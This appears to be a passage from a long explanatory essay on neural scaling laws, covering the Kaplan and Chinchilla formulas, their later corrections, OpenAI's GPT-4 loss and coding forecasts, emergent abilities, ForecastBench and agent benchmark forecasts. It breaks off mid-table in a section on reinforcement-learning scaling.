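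Error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in all four fields, but much more slowly than theory predicted. Most theoretical work had put the exponent at 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. In translation the exponent was about 0.13, so doubling the data cut the error by 8 or 9 percent, compared with 29 percent for an exponent of 0.5. Better network designs reduced the error but did not make it fall faster as data grew. Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to stop holding at both extremes, because with very little data a model can only guess, and with enough data the error levels off, since part of what the model has to predict is random.

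### The curve that GPT-3 tested

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of compute directly. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed

*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050,

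with *C* in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A hundredfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.79. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and the loss would move by only a few percent.

Four months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The new models extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude, and their losses deviated from it only slightly. This is probably the best public test of a loss forecast, because anyone could have read the curve in January and checked it in May. The evidence would be stronger if a laboratory other than OpenAI had trained the larger models.

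Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their law would have to fail. They expected training data to grow slowly as compute increased, and they had a separate formula for the lowest loss that a given amount of data allows. The two curves crossed at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the compute curve predicted a lower loss than the data allowed. They conjectured that Transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-4 later used more than 20 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and loss was still falling as compute increased. The conjecture was probably wrong because developers needed much more data per model than Kaplan and colleagues had thought.

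### Bigger models or more text

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, so

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The same budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to make *N* grow as *C*^0.73 and *D* as *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

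Developers acted on this. They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each. The first sign of a problem appeared in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), in which DeepMind's researchers plotted the losses of models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and found that they fell on nearly straight lines. Gopher, 40 times larger than the largest of these, was noticeably off the line on many datasets. The researchers thought that either Gopher had too little training or the trend was no longer a power law at that size.

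Another DeepMind team favoured the first explanation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained each model size for several different lengths of time, and for every level of compute picked the run with the lowest loss.
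- They set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each budget on models of different sizes. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses.

These methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, instead of 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's compute budget, this meant a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text.

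Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. The team warned that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test material, because it was trained on four times as much text. They had only these two comparable runs at full scale and none at sizes in between. They correctly predicted which of the two models would be better, which is easier than forecasting the exact loss of either.

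### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses has become the standard one:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

| Symbol | Published value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | | Loss in nats per token |
| *N* | | Number of parameters |
| *D* | | Number of training tokens |
| *E* | 1.69 | The floor: the loss of a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict text |
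| *A* | 406.4 | Sets the size of the penalty for a finite model |
| α | 0.34 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows |
| *B* | 410.7 | Sets the size of the penalty for finite training data |
| β | 0.28 | How fast that penalty shrinks as the data grows |

For Chinchilla itself, with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.4 × 10¹² tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Now suppose a developer makes both the model and the training text ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the compute. The model penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.2 and the data penalty by 10^0.28 ≈ 1.9, so the loss is

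1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The loss has fallen by only 6 percent, but the part above the floor has halved, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold rise in computing power would halve that part again.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model assigns the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric mean over all tokens. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to about 16 percent, and a perfect model would reach 18 percent.

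### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The most ambitious forecast of a model's loss appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's researchers couldn't afford to try out different settings on a run as large as GPT-4's, so they wanted methods that behaved the same way at every size, and they used forecasts to check that the run was going as it should. They trained smaller models by the same methods and fitted

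*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^*b* + *c*,

where *b* is negative and *c* is a floor like Chinchilla's *E*. The largest of these models had at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from it. As test material they took OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training set.

OpenAI says the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". OpenAI's graph covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The researchers therefore fitted the curve over roughly six orders of magnitude and extended it by four.

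Outsiders can't confirm much of this. OpenAI disclosed the forecast in March 2023 together with the outcome, and withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data. Nobody outside the company knows whether it made other forecasts that failed. The report also gives no figure for the error, and "high accuracy" can mean little when loss changes so slowly with compute. In the Chinchilla example, someone who expected a hundredfold rise in compute to have no effect would have been within 7 percent of the right loss. A fair score would compare the error with the part of the loss above the floor.

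The forecast is still good evidence, because the method is simple, the company needed it to work, and GPT-3 had already followed a published curve over a shorter extrapolation. But it is a single result, reported by the company that made the forecast, and it covers one kind of text.

### Why the advice of 2020 was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments produced a successful forecast of GPT-3's loss but badly wrong advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Two teams worked out in 2024 why the advice was wrong.

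Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied the original experiment as closely as they could and then changed one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73. (Batch size is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters.) On one of two datasets, the exponent moved as follows:

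| Setup | Exponent for model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 experiment | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the operations in the network's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without that schedule | 0.497 | 0.997 |

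The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for each token. Leaving it out understated the number of operations by about 10 percent in the larger models but by about 90 percent in the smallest. Warmup is the early stage of training in which developers gradually raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model, and small models needed more text just to finish it. Both mistakes mainly distorted the results for small models, so they changed the slope of the line.

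R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 being a perfect fit. The fit that gave the wrong exponent, 0.835, had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the fit that gave the right one. A researcher looking only at the plot would have had no reason to doubt the wrong exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the discrepancy to a similar counting problem. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, because this gave cleaner lines. These tables hold a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can hold more than half of a small model's. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training results for models of the sizes studied in 2020. When they left out the embeddings, the exponent came out at 0.74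 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings and 0.74 without.

The two explanations overlap but differ on how much each mistake contributed. Both teams reject the suggestion by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that the 2020 team went wrong by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Hoffmann's team had improved on the 2020 advice without knowing why it was wrong.

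### A mistake in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit of the study's formula. They didn't have the original data, so they used a graph from the published file, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

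The published constants didn't fit these runs. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio their other two methods supported. The published margin of error was also far too small. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the DeepMind team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it, and probably had fewer than 500.

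The DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, and it stopped before it found the best constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse, inflating the data penalty by 13 percent for a typical dataset of 10¹¹ tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and their formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction therefore supports the advice to developers but changes the forecasts of loss.

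*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results barely change across three versions of the Chinchilla models' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2 percent. Random errors and errors that multiply every count by the same factor do little damage. But errors that add a constant to every count or change steadily with model size, like the mistakes of 2020, can reverse the advice.

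### How a small error grows

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that at 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 rule for dividing compute gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gives 2.86 billion, a ratio of 1.6. Because the rules' exponents differ by 0.23, the ratio grows by a factor of 10^0.23 ≈ 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 7 at Gopher's budget, where the rules give about 485 billion and 69 billion parameters, and 14 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

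Following the 2020 rule also wastes a larger share of compute as the budget grows. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a developer who followed the rule at 10²¹ FLOP could have reached the same loss with 91 percent of the compute. At Gopher's budget, 30 percent would have been enough, and at 10²⁵ FLOP, only 13 percent. A laboratory could therefore have tested the rule on small models, hardly noticed the waste, and then wasted most of a very large budget.

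Loss forecasts diverge in the same way. The next table compares the losses that the Chinchilla formula predicts with its original unrounded constants and with the corrected ones, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | Less than 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
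| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 700 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.806 | 1.886 | 0.080 |
| 7 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |

For a model with a billion parameters, well inside the fitted range, the two formulas predict losses too close to tell apart by measurement. At 700 billion parameters their predictions differ by 0.080, which is more than the 0.069 between the corrected formula's prediction and its floor. Even the corrected estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03.

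The choice of curve matters as much as the constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies that fit a power law without a floor (the loss that even a perfect model would have) get an exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor, gives the same exponent at small scales, around 10²⁰ FLOP, where about a third of the loss is above the floor and can shrink. By Chinchilla's scale only about an eighth is above the floor, and the exponent is 0.02. A forecaster who started from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 and kept using 0.05 would predict 1.54 after a hundredfold rise in compute, which is below the formula's floor.

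Hoffmann and colleagues also saw bending in their own data. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest third of their best runs, the lines gave different predictions for larger budgets. They left this for later work and noted that the best large models might be even smaller than they had calculated.

### How reliable newer fits are

Researchers have since tested how well these curves extrapolate, with mixed results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that performance at large scale has been hard to predict, and cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates difficult to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. In the paper's own experiments, however, even models with only a few million parameters followed scaling laws when carefully tuned, although researchers have to be cautious when extrapolating from them.

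A formula that fits existing training runs better doesn't necessarily forecast others better. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one that links model size and data more closely. On one large set of runs, the new formula's error inside the fitted range is about half of Chinchilla's. Far outside the range, the two do almost equally badly, with errors of 2.32 and 2.46, and Chinchilla's error is three times its error inside the range. When both are fitted to only an L-shaped part of the runs, the new formula does much better far outside the range, with an error of 1.57 compared with Chinchilla's 9.82.

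*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies the Rashomon effect in scaling laws, which is statisticians' name for very different models fitting the same data about equally well. A theory that predicted which curve to expect would help researchers choose between them. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations with the ideal gas law, which physicists found before they could explain it by the motion of molecules, and hoped that somebody would find a similar explanation for loss. For *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), researchers trained models to predict random walks, in which each step along a network of points is partly a matter of chance. The losses followed power laws about as well as they do for language. In nearly every case, a power law's average squared error was 5 to 100 times smaller than an exponential curve's. Power laws therefore aren't peculiar to language, which gives forecasters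 some reason to expect them in new settings but doesn't help them locate the floor below which loss won't fall.

### When fresh text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues trained all the models in their analysis on less than one pass through the data. Their formula therefore assumes that every token is new, a condition developers may not be able to meet for much longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the training data supply was 400 trillion.

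A developer who is short of text can train a model on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) presents a formula that accounts for this decline. The researchers fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, some of which had been trained on their data 64 times over. They report that the formula extrapolated well to models up to 20 times larger than those they had fitted. This is a real test because the larger models were not used in the fit. But the largest had less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test near the size at which developers will run short of text.

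### How far ahead the forecasts have reached

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted models | Public before the result? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPT-3 | About 100 times the compute | Yes | Small deviations |
| Loss of Gopher, from a line through smaller models | 40 times the size | No | Noticeable miss on many datasets |
| Best model size for Gopher's budget | About 190 times the compute | No | Chinchilla beat Gopher |
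| Loss of GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the compute | No | "High accuracy", no figure given |
| Loss with repeated text | 2 to 20 times the size | No | Carried over cleanly |

Scaling-law researchers have publicly shown that they can predict loss about two orders of magnitude of compute ahead, or four if OpenAI's account of GPT-4 is accurate. The chess engineers managed a little over two. Gopher's miss shows that even a shorter extrapolation can fail when developers scale up in the wrong proportions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also finds a limit of about two orders of magnitude for predicting task scores.

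No scaling-law researcher has a forecasting record that extends to Kokotajlo's 10³⁵ FLOP, almost ten orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need nearly 30 times as much text as the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates for the total supply. If the text existed, the published Chinchilla formula would put the loss about 0.005 above its floor. The original and corrected fits of that formula disagree about the floor by more than twenty times that amount.

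## Predicting abilities from compute

Predicting what the next model can do requires a second forecast beyond that of its loss, one that uses loss or compute to predict scores on tasks. A single skill barely affects the average loss, so a researcher can correctly predict that a model's loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.81 without knowing whether the model will be able to add long numbers or fix a faulty program.

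### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's error rate per step. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* solves the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Steps right | Ten-step tasks solved | −ln(share solved) |
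|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 20% | 0.00001% | 16.1 |
| 10²¹ | 60% | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 10²² | 80% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 90% | 35% | 1.05 |
| 10²⁴ | 95% | 60% | 0.51 |
| 10²⁵ | 97.5% | 78% | 0.25 |

The error rate per step falls by the same rule throughout. But a researcher who gave the two smallest models a hundred ten-step tasks would probably see at most one success, and might decide that the ability was out of reach. A model with a hundred times more compute than the second model solves more than a third of the tasks.

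The researcher could have predicted this by scoring each step separately, or by extrapolating the logarithm of the success rate, which the last column shows. Once errors are fairly rare, the values in that column roughly halve from row to row, so a power law fits them. The second method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Emergent abilities

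In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

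The compute at which an ability appears also varies between model families. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 10²³ FLOP for the same sums, five times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds, so a threshold measured on one family is a poor forecast for another.

In response, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in the 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that researchers create many of the jumps by their choice of metric. A test that gives no credit for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten hides progress in the same way as the ten-step tasks above. With a metric that gives partial credit, the same models may improve smoothly. Testing on too few questions can also hide small gains.

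Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their emergent tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answers, and found that it improved even among models whose accuracy was close to random. But they thought metrics didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to earn partial credit. The improving loss also didn't show how much compute a model would need before its accuracy rose. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, later studies found that careful choice of metrics removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

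Scoring answers with partial credit helps forecasters more than users. An engineer who needs correct sums can't use a program that gets nine out of ten digits right, so for that engineer the ability does arrive suddenly.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made a forecast of ability as well as its forecast of GPT-4's loss. It used HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model has to write short Python functions. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI's researchers registered predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They used the logarithm of the pass rate, as in the last column of the example above:

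−average of log(pass rate) = α · *C*^(−*k*),

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, *C* is training compute, and α and *k* are positive constants.

The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and made a forecast for each group. They report that the forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. They left out the 15 hardest problems because they couldn't estimate a pass rate from models that almost never solved them. As with the loss forecast, OpenAI published the prediction together with the result.

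This is impressive for a thousandfold jump in compute. But the method covers only problems that smaller models can already solve sometimes, so it doesn't cover new abilities, which those models lack by definition.

OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. It came from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on. The task is to decide whether somebody was right to take a bet. If a woman pays $10 for a 1 percent chance of $100 and wins, she was still wrong to bet, because the bet returns only $1 on average. The question comes after several worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model that bases its answer on the outcome therefore matches every example but gets the question wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models can do worse on a task when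 a wrong answer is a likelier continuation of the text than the right one.

Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone who carefully measured the smaller models and extrapolated from them would have forecast that GPT-4 would do even worse.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many of the best-known tests are multiple-choice exams, which involve no chain of steps, yet their scores are also hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the probability that a model gives the correct answer to the mark it receives. The model gets the mark only if it considers the correct answer likelier than each wrong answer on offer.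 A larger model can therefore give the correct answer a higher probability and still lose the mark, as in this invented case:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 1% | 5% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed training compute. For about 90 percent of the questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When they compared the correct answer with the wrong ones, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

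The Brier score gives partial credit, but it didn't restore the lost correlation. This limits the 2023 argument, whose three authors all worked on the new study too. A forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues thought might be possible.

Some of the irregularities in results on single questions cancel when a researcher averages over many. In 2024, David Owen studied BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that compute predicts the average score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). An average is useful to a company that wants to know whether its next model will be better overall, but much less useful for predicting one ability, such as finding flaws in software.

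Meta's researchers forecast benchmark scores for the largest Llama 3 model in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They first used small models to relate training compute to the log probability of a benchmark's correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that log probability to accuracy. They report that the forecast extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the final model's performance.

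That is farther than OpenAI's coding forecast reached, but only the first step extrapolated that far. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones. The largest has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the largest Llama 3 model used. Meta could therefore see much of the S-curve before it made the forecast.

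### How many tasks follow a simple law

Successful forecasts may come from tasks that happen to be predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common such tasks are. Only 18 (39 percent) had scores that followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of loss. As loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

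Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. In the earlier study, researchers had trained some models on the dataset C4 and others on the dataset RedPajama, then tested them on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to score higher at the same loss, but when they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score higher.

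Small differences in the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The first study gave the models fewer answer choices, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

Compute may still improve the other 61 percent of abilities, which did not fit a straight line. A task on which large models suddenly succeed does not fit the line, even though compute helped. A trend can also be missing because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and accept that better techniques may overcome the problems.

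Researchers have made some progress since. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size, its design or the way it splits text into tokens. This fits the reversals that Lourie and colleagues saw between datasets. But laboratories rarely keep their training data the same from one model to the next.

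*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study from Apple, leaves out loss and reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute if developers hold the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network that forecasts accuracy from a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error in accuracy was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. Because it extends an existing series of scores, it should be more useful to a developer in the middle of a training run than to someone planning a model a thousand times larger.

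Two obstacles to a general law relating compute to ability remain. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that constants fitted to one model and one benchmark don't carry over to others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the training developers do after pretraining a model on text can shift its scores considerably, even when pretraining compute stays the same.

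### A forecast of when models would match superforecasters

One published forecast named the amount of compute at which models would match a group of human experts. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, compared language models with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier forecasting questions. On 200 questions about future events, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The general public scored 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Karger and colleagues then fitted a line to the models' scores:

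Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 · ln(*C*).

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the score by 0.028. The line reaches the superforecasters' level at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸, a factor of almost 900. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.67 and a p-value of 0.046. Together, these two figures imply that the line was fitted to only about nine models.

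Around mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, while today's models answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. It also suspected models of copying market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

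Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first objection seems right, and the institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn. The complaint about working alone is weaker, because Karger and colleagues report that participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through the nine-day exercise.

Copying market forecasts matters most for a claim about compute, because a model that repeats a market price scores about as well as the people who trade there, however much compute went into training it. In 2024 the best models had also seen the markets' forecasts. The best score was 0.122 with those forecasts and 0.136 without them (lower is better).

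Evidence from outside ForecastBench suggests that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems perform about equally well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about fifty questions, and an AI system came third. The post describes the best humans and the best systems as too close to tell apart, with a slight edge for the systems in finance and for humans elsewhere. But these systems add research software to an ordinary model. Metaculus estimated that such software improves forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and none of that gain comes from training compute.

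Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster in a survey expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Beating the baseline is harder than being statistically indistinguishable from it, so the announcement doesn't yet prove either group wrong.

Nobody can check the compute projection exactly, because laboratories have stopped publishing their training compute. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4, they passed 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about May 2025 and reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. Parity in mid-2026 would then have taken six or seven times as much compute as the central estimate, which is well inside the interval. But the interval is so wide that, on the same assumption, parity at any date from early 2024 to mid-2028 would also have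 fallen inside it. The projection was right about the general direction, but it was too vague to show that Karger and colleagues understood how compute produces good forecasts.

### Forecasts of agent scores for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted more precisely how well agents, models that work through a task with tools such as a command line, would score in January 2026. They first tested six methods by hiding later results for 38 models and predicting them from earlier ones. Some methods started from training compute and others from a model's release date. Some first predicted an intermediate measure, either a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, or a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

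| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best forecasting methods started from the date. They predicted the leading models' abilities better than methods that started from training compute, probably because the date also reflects improvements in AI techniques. The comparison is rough, since there are few leading models and some test periods covered only two months.

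For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the date to predict the Chatbot Arena rating, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, they expected 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent with the best available tools. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with simple tools and 62 percent with the best.

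In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored about 74 percent on the benchmark's leaderboard for a minimal setup, where models have only a command line. The forecast for the best setup was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for the minimal setup was about 20 points too low. The newer models needed much less help from special tools than Pimpale and colleagues had assumed. The researchers had warned that their method left out models that reason at length before they answer, so progress might be faster than forecast.

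The benchmark then proved faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A score near 90 percent may therefore partly reflect memorization, and a forecaster who predicted it correctly would have learned little about programming ability.

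The other forecasts for that month were 55 to 66 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering on which human experts score 1. These forecasts are harder to check because laboratories give their models different tools and numbers of attempts. The 95 percent interval for when agents would match the experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

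### Reinforcement learning and inference need new laws

The loss formulas and most of the forecasts above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage with its reasoning model o3 as with the earlier o1.

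The Chinchilla formula can't describe this stage, because the model is learning to solve problems and not to predict new text. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on mathematics problems that they had kept out of the training. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*),

where *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling that it approaches, *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

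Training recipes have different ceilings, so the recipe that leads early may fall behind later. The next table compares two invented recipes that both start at 20 percent, with *B* = 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 50 percent and makes half its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The slow recipe has a ceiling of 65 percent and makes half its gain by 12,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
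|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 35% | 31% |
| 16,000 | 44% | 46% |
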